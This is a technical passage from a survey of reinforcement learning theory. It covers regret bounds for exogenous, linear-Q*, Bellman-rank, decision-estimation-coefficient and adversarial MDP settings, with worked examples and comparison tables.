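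At each step, K observations are spread over $S_{\rm ex}$ states. If the error after $n$ observations of a state is $H/\sqrt n$, the errors at one step add up to at most $2H\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}K}$, and summing over the H steps gives the leading term of the bound, $2H^2\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}K}$. Liang and colleagues' own bound for a greedy algorithm of this kind, $H^2S_{\rm ex}\sqrt K$, is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}}$. Maran and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{S_{\rm ex}K}$ on some problem. The leading term therefore has the optimal dependence on the number of exogenous states, but it is larger than this lower bound by a factor of order $H^2$.

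Liang and colleagues compared their greedy algorithm with an optimistic version of it on small random problems and on a storage task with changing prices, and the greedy version had lower regret in both. Maran and colleagues compared ExAVI with UCBVI on a problem where a taxi has to learn where traffic jams occur. ExAVI found the best route within a few episodes, while UCBVI needed thousands. However, UCBVI also had to learn how the taxi moves, which ExAVI knew from the start, so this experiment is weak evidence about exploration itself.

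The assumption that the agent knows the controllable part is essential. Liang and colleagues prove that for every purely greedy algorithm there is a tabular problem with unknown controllable transitions or unknown rewards on which its regret is linear. The same happens in the two-step problem of the first section when an agent without a bonus underestimates action b. Maran and colleagues suggest learning the controllable dynamics along with the exogenous ones, but a greedy agent won't be enough for that in general.

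### A linear optimal Q-function is not enough

In a linear MDP, the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features. Efficient learning is not guaranteed if only the optimal Q-function is known to be linear, meaning that $Q_h^*(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ for known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta_h$. Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2021 that the number of samples needed can then be exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even if the agent may sample any state and action. In the same year, Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade proved that learning over episodes can take exponentially long even if every suboptimal action also has a constant gap.

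A construction similar to the second result shows what goes wrong. It uses m unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product between −1/6 and 1/6. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so m can grow exponentially with d. There is one state for each vector, and an action in state i picks another vector j. Let $p_{ij} = v_i^\top v_j + 1/3$, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent doesn't know which of the vectors is the special one, $v_*$, and it starts in a state other than the one for $v_*$.

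- Picking the secret vector pays $p_{i*}$ and ends the episode.
- Picking any other vector j costs $p_{ij}/3$. With probability $p_{ij}$ the agent moves to state j, and otherwise the episode is over.
- At the last step, picking j pays $p_{ij}\,v_j^\top v_*$.

The best policy picks the secret vector at once. After any other choice j, the agent reaches state j with probability $p_{ij}$ and can then collect $p_{j*}$, so

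$$Q^*(i,j) = p_{ij}\big(p_{j*}-\tfrac13\big) = \big(p_{ij}v_j\big)^\top v_*.$$

This is linear in the known features $p_{ij}v_j$, and the same formula holds for the secret vector and at the last step. Picking the secret vector has value at least 1/6 and any other choice has value at most 1/12, so the gap is at least 1/12 everywhere.

The agent learns nothing about the secret from the other actions before the last step, which it reaches with probability at most $2^{-(H-1)}$. It therefore has to try the m vectors one by one or reach the last step by chance. This construction cannot be a linear MDP, because the transition probabilities would also have to be linear in the features. That would require vectors μ(j′) with $v_j^\top\mu(j') = 1$ if j = j′ and 0 otherwise, which cannot exist when there are more vectors $v_j$ than dimensions.

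*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) lists a lower bound of order $2^d$ for problems in which only $Q^*$ is linear, but one of order $d$ if the transitions are also deterministic.

### Bellman rank and Bellman eluder dimension

The search for a general condition began with properties that tabular and linear problems share. Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed the Bellman rank in 2017. Suppose the agent has a class of candidate Q-functions that contains $Q^*$. For two candidates f and g, let the agent follow the greedy policy of g up to step h and then take the action that f rates highest. The average Bellman error of f is

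$$E_h(g,f) = \mathbb E\Big[f_h(s_h,a_h) - r_h - \max_a f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)\Big].$$

The average Bellman error of f under the greedy policy of g is zero for $f = Q^*$, whatever g is. At each step, these errors form a matrix with a row for each g and a column for each f. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of this matrix over all steps. In a tabular problem, each entry is a sum over states of the probability that the greedy policy of g reaches the state times the error of f there, so the rank is at most S. In a linear MDP it is at most d.

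A low rank M limits how often the agent can be wrong. Suppose the agent plays the greedy policy of the most optimistic remaining candidate. If the candidate overestimates the value of its own policy, its Bellman error is nonzero at some step, since these errors add up to the overestimate. The agent then discards every candidate with a nonzero error in that policy's row for that step. The remaining candidates have zero error in every row used so far, so if one of them later turns out to be wrong, the row that reveals its error must be linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most M times per step. When the agent has to estimate the errors from data, the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in M, A, H and the logarithm of the number of candidates.

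Rank is fragile because a tiny change to a matrix can give it full rank. The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced for bandits in 2013, replaces linear independence with a more robust condition. A new point is independent of the earlier ones at scale ε if two functions in the class differ by more than ε at the new point, even though their squared differences at the earlier points sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of its predecessors. It is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, for linear functions of d features, and it is A for arbitrary functions on A arms.

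Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi introduced the Bellman eluder dimension in 2021. It applies this idea to Bellman errors. The "points" are the distributions of states and actions that policies produce. If the class is also closed under Bellman updates, regret grows like $\sqrt K$ times the square root of the dimension, with further factors that depend on H and the size of the class.

Both conditions are sufficient for efficient learning, but nobody has shown that either is necessary.

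### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues looked for a measure that bounds regret from both sides. Suppose the agent knows a class of models that contains the true one, and let $\bar M$ be its current estimate. Write M(π) for the probability distribution of everything the agent sees in one episode of M under policy π. The decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC, is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\bar M) = \min_p\,\max_M\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_M^* - V_M^\pi - \gamma\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

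where $D^2(P,Q) = \sum_o\big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\big)^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance.

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is the value of a game. The agent, knowing only the estimate, chooses a distribution p over policies. An opponent who knows p then chooses the worst model M in the class. The difference $V_M^* - V_M^\pi$ is the regret of one episode in M. The distance $D^2$ measures how different an episode would look in M and in the estimate, and therefore how much evidence the agent gains against the estimate. The number γ is the regret the agent will accept for one unit of evidence. If the DEC is small, then in any model where the agent's regret is large, its observations soon contradict the estimate.

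For a bandit with A arms that pay 1 or 0, the calculation is short. Let the estimate be that every arm succeeds half the time, and let model i raise the success rate of arm i to 1/2 + Δ. In model i, the agent loses Δ unless it plays arm i, and only that arm gives any evidence, about Δ² per pull. Against model i, the game is worth

$$\Delta(1-p_i) - \gamma p_i\Delta^2.$$

The opponent picks the arm that the agent plays least, so the agent should play all arms equally often. The value is then $\big[(A-1)\Delta-\gamma\Delta^2\big]/A$, and the opponent's best gap is Δ = (A − 1)/(2γ), which gives

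$$\frac{(A-1)^2}{4A\gamma}.$$

With ten arms and γ = 1,000, the worst gap is 0.0045 and the value is 0.002. Foster and colleagues prove that A/γ is the right order over all possible estimates.

If the agent also sees the rewards of the arms it didn't pull, the decision-estimation coefficient falls to order $1/\gamma$, however many arms there are. When the Hellinger distance between the true model and the estimate is $x$, the arm that looks best under the estimate is at most $2x$ worse than the true best arm. The coefficient subtracts $\gamma x^2$ from this regret, which leaves at most $2x-\gamma x^2 \le 1/\gamma$. Greedy play is therefore enough, as in the exogenous problems.

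The distance has to compare whole distributions, not just average rewards. Foster and colleagues describe a bandit in which the far decimal places of the best arm's rewards encode its index. This barely changes the averages, but one pull of the best arm reveals that it is best, so regret never needs to exceed order A.

### Bounds from both sides

The upper bound comes from an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. Before each episode, the agent estimates the model from all its data, solves the game for that estimate and draws a policy from the solution p. Adding and subtracting $\gamma D^2$ splits the regret of an episode into two parts. One is at most the DEC, because the true model is among those the opponent could have chosen, and the other is γ times the error of the estimate. Over K episodes,

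$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) \le K\max_{\bar M}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\bar M) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est},$$

where Est is the total squared Hellinger error of the estimates. For a finite class, it can be kept to the order of the logarithm of the number of models.

In the other direction, every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\max_\gamma\,\min\big\{K\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\;\gamma\big\}$$

on some model in the class, up to logarithms, where the DEC now covers only models close to the estimate. For the bandit, γ = $\sqrt{AK}$ balances the two terms and gives the correct rate, $\sqrt{AK}$. The table shows what Foster and colleagues obtain for other problems when the total reward of an episode is at most 1, ignoring logarithms and, for linear MDPs, powers of H.

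| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | $\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Tabular MDP | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ |
| Linear bandit | $\sqrt{dK}$ | $d\sqrt K$ |
| Linear MDP | $\sqrt{dK}$ | $d\sqrt K$ |

*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) used a constrained version of the DEC to close the gaps between the upper and lower bounds, except that only the upper bound contains Est. Instead of subtracting a penalty for a model's expected squared distance from the estimate, the constrained version lets the opponent choose only models for which that distance is at most ε². For the bandit, the opponent can then create a gap of about $\varepsilon\sqrt A$. The lower bound on regret is K times the constrained DEC at $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{1/K}$, and the upper bound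 is K times the same quantity at $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}/K}$. For the bandit these are $\sqrt{AK}$ and $\sqrt{AK\,\mathrm{Est}}$. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) softens the cutoff, so that a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

Which bound has the right order depends on the problem. For a bandit with A arms, it is the lower bound. Estimating every arm makes Est of order A, so the upper bound is $A\sqrt K$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt A$. Foster, Kakade and colleagues also prove a bound in which the logarithm of the number of policies replaces Est. It gives $\sqrt{AK\log A}$, but the proof shows only that a suitable algorithm exists. For linear bandits, the upper bound has the right order. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding an arm within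 ε of the best takes of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. The DEC alone gives only $d/\varepsilon^2$, and Est, which is of order d, supplies the missing factor.

Chen, Foster and colleagues trace the problem to the proof of the lower bound, which compares a reference model with one alternative at a time, while the $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ bound needs many alternatives at once. They add a second measure, the fractional covering number. It is the smallest N for which some distribution over policies, chosen before seeing any data, has this property: for every model, a policy drawn from it is near-optimal with probability at least 1/N. For a bandit with A arms and one good arm, N = A. Together, the fractional covering number and the DEC close the gap up to polynomial factors for every convex class of models (one that contains all mixtures of its members).

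That condition excludes the class of all tabular MDPs. An environment that picks one of two MDPs by a hidden coin flip before each episode is generally not an MDP itself, because the early part of the episode gives evidence about which one was picked. Polynomial factors are also a looser standard than in the tabular results, where only logarithmic factors remain in dispute.

### Running these algorithms

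*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the DEC both bounds regret from below and determines how much the algorithm should explore. But using it requires solving a game over all policies and models before every episode, and nobody knows how to do this quickly for large classes. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the exact solution is unnecessary for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees information about the situation before choosing an arm. Any rule for choosing p with a proven upper bound on the game's value gives the same regret guarantee, with that bound in place of the DEC, so a simple formula for p can replace solving the game.

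For problems with many steps, efficient algorithms still come from work on particular classes. In a kernel MDP, rewards and transitions are linear in a possibly infinite list of features, which the agent handles through a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, give an algorithm for Matérn kernels, a standard family that describes functions of limited smoothness. It runs in time polynomial in K and has regret of order

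$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},\qquad \beta = 1+\frac{2\nu}{d},$$

up to logarithms, where ν is the smoothness and d the number of coordinates that describe a state and action. For ν = 5/2 and d = 2, regret grows like $K^{0.80}$, so halving the average loss takes about 33 times as many episodes, compared with four times under $\sqrt K$ regret.

In this setting, the agent plays two policies per round and, instead of rewards, sees only which of the two episodes someone preferred. An earlier algorithm for ordinary rewards had sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels, but no polynomial-time implementation of it is known.

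## Changing losses and totals-only feedback

Apart from the learner that compares pairs of episodes, the algorithms so far either know or observe the reward of each step, and they assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. But travel times change daily with traffic, and a course of treatment may produce only one measurable result at the end. In an adversarial MDP, an opponent picks a new loss function for every episode, while the transitions stay the same and the agent still has to learn them. Papers in this area use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. Their guarantees hold for every sequence of losses, so the opponent can represent any source of change, hostile or not.

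### The best fixed policy in hindsight

Let $V_k^\pi$ be the expected total loss of policy π in episode k. Regret is now

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi^k} - \min_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K V_k^\pi,$$

which compares the agent with the single policy that turns out best over the whole run. Comparing it with the best policy for each episode would ask too much. Suppose a fair coin decides in each of 10,000 episodes which of two actions loses 1, while the other loses nothing. Every agent loses 5,000 on average, and someone who knew each flip in advance would lose nothing. The better of the two fixed actions loses about 4,960, so the agent's regret is about 40.

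The agent also has to randomise. If its actions are predictable, the opponent can assign a loss of 1 to the action it will choose in each episode and 0 to the others. The agent's total loss over K episodes is then K, while some fixed action has a total loss of at most K/A. UCB chooses actions by a deterministic rule, so its regret against this opponent can grow linearly in K.

### Occupancy measures

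The occupancy measure of a policy, $q_h^\pi(s,a)$, is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. In the two-step problem of the first section, an agent that plays b with probability 0.5 is in y at step 2 with probability 0.35 and in x with probability 0.65. The expected loss of an episode is

$$V_k^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^\pi(s,a)\,\ell_{k,h}(s,a) = \langle q^\pi,\ell_k\rangle,$$

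where $\ell_{k,h}(s,a)$ is the loss of the pair in episode k. This is linear in q, although it is not linear in the policy's own probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of earlier choices. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, in which the probability of entering each state equals the probability of leaving it. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for state s gives back the policy. The agent's problem is therefore to pick a point in a convex set before each episode, with a linear loss that it learns about afterwards.

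The agent sees the loss only at the state-action pairs it visits. If it knew the transitions, it could correct for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of visiting that pair. Suppose the agent visits a pair in 10% of episodes and the loss there is 0.6. The estimate is 6 after a visit and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. These importance-weighted estimates are right on average but noisy when visits are rare.

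Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) then chooses

$$q^k = \arg\min_q\Big\{\Big\langle q,\sum_{i<k}\hat\ell_i\Big\rangle + \frac1\eta\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\log q_h(s,a)\Big\},$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ are the loss estimates and η is a learning rate. The first part favours policies that would have done well so far. The second, the regulariser, keeps the policy random and stops it from changing abruptly. With one state and one step, the agent plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\times\text{estimated total loss}}$.

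The regret of this method is at most about

$$\frac{H\log(HSA)}{\eta} + \eta\sum_k\langle q^k,\hat\ell_k^{\,2}\rangle.$$

A pair with visit probability q has an average squared estimate of at most 1/q, so it contributes at most 1 to the inner product on average. The second term is therefore at most ηHSAK. The best η gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$, up to logarithmic factors. Alexander Zimin and Gergely Neu obtained this rate in 2013 and proved it optimal when the agent knows the transitions.

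### A deliberate bias

An agent that doesn't know the transitions knows neither the set of possible occupancy measures nor the visit probabilities to divide by. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, handle both problems with a set of plausible transitions like UCRL2's. The agent optimises over the occupancy measures that some plausible transitions allow, and it estimates losses by

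$$\hat\ell_{k,h}(s,a) = \frac{\ell_{k,h}(s,a)}{u_h^k(s,a)+\gamma}\ \text{ after a visit, and 0 otherwise.}$$

Here $u_h^k(s,a)$, the upper occupancy bound, is the largest visit probability under any plausible transitions, and γ is a small constant. (Their update is online mirror descent, a close relative of FTRL that penalises distance from the previous occupancy measure.)

With high probability, u is at least the true visit probability, so the estimates are too low on average. In the example above, u = 0.12 and γ = 0.005 lower the average estimate from 0.6 to 0.48. A low estimate makes an uncertain pair appear to have a low loss, which encourages the agent to visit it, as an exploration bonus does. If the estimate were too high, the agent might avoid a good pair and rarely collect the data to correct the error. In the proof, the bias on the best fixed policy can only help, and the bias on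 the agent's own policy shrinks as the agent collects data. The constant γ caps the estimates, and the proof of the high-probability bound requires this cap. An earlier algorithm by Aviv Rosenberg and Yishay Mansour divided by an estimated probability that could be too high or too low, and they could prove only a rate of $K^{3/4}$.

Jin and colleagues bound the regret by $L|X|\sqrt{|A|T}$, up to logarithms, where L is the number of steps, T the number of episodes and |X| the number of states summed over all steps. Replacing |X| with HS gives

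$$H^2S\sqrt{AK} = \sqrt{H^4S^2AK},$$

the same as UCRL2's rate for step-dependent transitions. The lower bound is still $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, so the gap is a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, or 10 in the running example with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10.

*B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the gap to two terms in the regret, the difference between planned and true occupancy and the bias on the agent's own policy. The proof bounds both by the total error in the transition probabilities, which covers every possible value function. UCRL2's regret bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ for the same reason. The changing losses don't cause the gap, since the FTRL part of the regret is only of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$.

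### Closing the gap

The gap stayed open until November 2026, when Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, became the first to obtain the right dependence on S. Past data give a poor estimate of how often the current policy visits a pair, because they come from other policies and the agent used them to choose this one. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore estimate the visit probability from later episodes. If a policy visits a pair with probability q, the next visit takes 1/q episodes on average, or ten episodes when q is 0.1, so the waiting time is an estimate of 1/q. The policy keeps changing in the meantime, but the agent can correct for this by rejecting some of the later episodes, using only the action probabilities, which it knows.

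Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, refine this idea and reach the lower bound up to logarithms. Their agent stores each observed loss with a weight w that starts at 1. In every later episode, it adds wℓ/c to the losses that FTRL uses, where c is a constant times a logarithm, and multiplies w by 1 − q̃/c, where q̃ is an estimate of the visit probability q from that episode alone. Leaving out γ, the total that the agent adds is on average

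$$\frac{\ell}{c}\sum_{m=0}^\infty\Big(1-\frac qc\Big)^m = \frac{\ell}{q},$$

the importance-weighted estimate, although the agent never computes q. To handle the difference between planned and true occupancy, the agent compares the value of each state it reaches with the value its estimated transitions predicted. It adds this difference to the losses too, so FTRL accounts for the model's errors directly.

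Zhang independently matched the lower bound in expectation. Zhang's algorithm holds each policy fixed for a block of episodes and uses them to estimate the policy's value function. The regret depends on the squares of the remaining transition errors, and the sum of these squares no longer grows like $\sqrt K$.

The table converts the leading terms, without logarithms, and gives their factors above the lower bound for H = 10.

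| Result | Leading term | Factor, S = 10 | Factor, S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ | 10 | 100 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^6SAK}$ | 32 | 32 |
| Li and Tsuchiya; Zhang | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 1 | 1 |

Changing losses therefore don't raise the optimal rate for large K. Showing the agent every loss after each episode wouldn't lower the rate either, because the hard problems used to prove the lower bound all share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transitions.

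However, the new guarantees are useful only for extremely long runs. After conversion, Li and Tsuchiya's bound has a second term of order $H^6S^3A^2\max\{SA,H\}$, which is 80 billion in the running example. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2019 bound is smaller until about $4\times10^{15}$ episodes. The algorithm also starts slowly because, in this example, it doesn't use a transition until it has seen that transition trillions of times. Before then, it learns only from the losses of the first step.

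### Seeing only the total

With aggregate feedback, the agent sees the states it visits but only the sum of its losses over the episode. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) notes that this happens wherever only the outcome of a whole trajectory is observable.

When the agent sees only an episode's total loss, it can't tell which step caused a loss, so it can't compute the estimates above. Some of the missing information is unrecoverable. For example, if every loss at step 1 rose by 0.1 and every loss at step 2 fell by 0.1, no episode's total would change. The agent doesn't need this information, because policies are compared only by their expected total loss. That expected total is still $\langle q^\pi,\ell_k\rangle$, so each episode gives one noisy measurement of a linear function of the occupancy measure, as in a linear bandit.

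The agent chooses an occupancy measure under its estimated transitions, but its loss depends on the occupancy measure under the true transitions. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2021) describes this as a linear bandit with a distorted action. For tabular problems, the 2025 paper gives algorithms that adapt to how the losses are generated, with regret polylogarithmic in $K$ if the losses follow a fixed distribution and of order $\sqrt K$ if an adversary chooses them.

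Learning in linear MDPs was difficult even when the agent saw the loss at every step. The regret of efficient algorithms fell from order $K^{14/15}$ in 2021 to $K^{3/4}$ in 2024. Halving the average regret per episode takes about 33,000 times as many episodes at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second. A known method achieved the optimal $\sqrt K$ rate, but it treated exponentially many policies as separate arms, so it was not computationally efficient.

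In October 2026, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* achieved $\sqrt K$ regret in polynomial time using only each episode's total loss. Its algorithm represents each policy by its expected features at all H steps, a vector of dH numbers. The expected total loss is linear in this vector, but the agent doesn't know which vectors are possible because that depends on the unknown transitions. It therefore keeps a convex set that contains all the possible vectors with high probability.

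1. The agent forms a probability distribution over the set that favours vectors with low estimated loss, and picks 2dH points around its mean.
2. For each point, it looks for a mixture of policies whose average features match the point, using optimistic planning on past transitions. If the planning shows that no policy mixture can match it, the agent cuts that part off the set and returns to step 1.
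3. It picks one of the points at random, plays one policy from the matching mixture and observes the total loss.
4. It updates the loss estimate from that total and the point's distance and direction from the mean, with a correction for imperfect matches.

The regret is of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, which is "rate-optimal" only in K. With d = H = 10, the bound is ten million times the lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ and exceeds HK until about $10^{17}$ episodes. The algorithm is also "efficient" only in a relative sense, since the agent matches every point with a mixture of K policies and plans once for each policy. This takes at least $2\times10^{14}$ planning calls in a run of a million episodes.

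An agent that sees each step's loss can do better. Kulkarni and colleagues apply their delayed estimates to linear MDPs and obtain regret of order $d^3H^4\sqrt K$ with high probability, without such planning calls. The leading term of this bound falls below $HK$ after about $10^{12}$ episodes in the same example.

### When the transitions change too

If the opponent also chooses new transitions for every episode, the best policy may have to remember how it reached a state. With fixed transitions, the current state and step are enough. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two sets of transitions, one used in three of every five episodes and the other in the remaining two. Both lead to the same final state, but the right action there depends on which set is in use. A policy that looks only at the current state has to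 settle on one action and loses 2/5 on average. The middle state of the episode differs between the two sets, so a policy that remembers it loses nothing.

Estimating the transitions doesn't help here, because the best policy for the average transitions may be bad for the actual sequence. Wang and colleagues instead run FTRL over whole trajectories. They divide an episode's total loss by the probability that the policy would choose those actions in those states, plus a small γ. The agent knows its own action probabilities, so it needs no model. In this report's notation (they write K for the number of steps and T for episodes), the regret is of order

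$$\sqrt{(SA)^HK},$$

up to logarithms, where $(SA)^H$ is the number of possible trajectories.

They prove a lower bound of the same order once K exceeds about $4(SA)^H\log K$, and for smaller K they prove that some problem forces regret linear in K, up to logarithms. They start with a problem in which the agent must learn the right last action separately for each of $S^H$ state histories. This is a bandit with $S^H$ contexts, which already gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{S^HAK}$, exponential in H. Proving the full rate takes a more elaborate argument, since what the agent learns about one trajectory may reveal part of the best policy for others.

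The table shows how fast the threshold grows for S = 10 and A = 2.

| Steps H | HSA, the scale with fixed transitions | Trajectories $(SA)^H$ | Episodes before regret must fall below linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 8,000 | 410,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.2 million | 250 million |
| 10 | 200 | 10 trillion | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |

At a million episodes per second, the last entry would take about 45 years. Wang and colleagues suggest that better computers, including quantum ones, could make their method more widely usable. Faster hardware would help with the optimisation, which runs over all the trajectories. They also describe a variant that updates only the histories the agent has visited. But the lower bound is on the number of episodes, so more computing power can't remove it.

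Unless episodes are very short, a useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on how the transitions change. Earlier algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt K$ plus a term that measures the total change in the transitions. This bound is good if the transitions differ from their usual values in only a few episodes, but it guarantees nothing useful if they change substantially in every episode.
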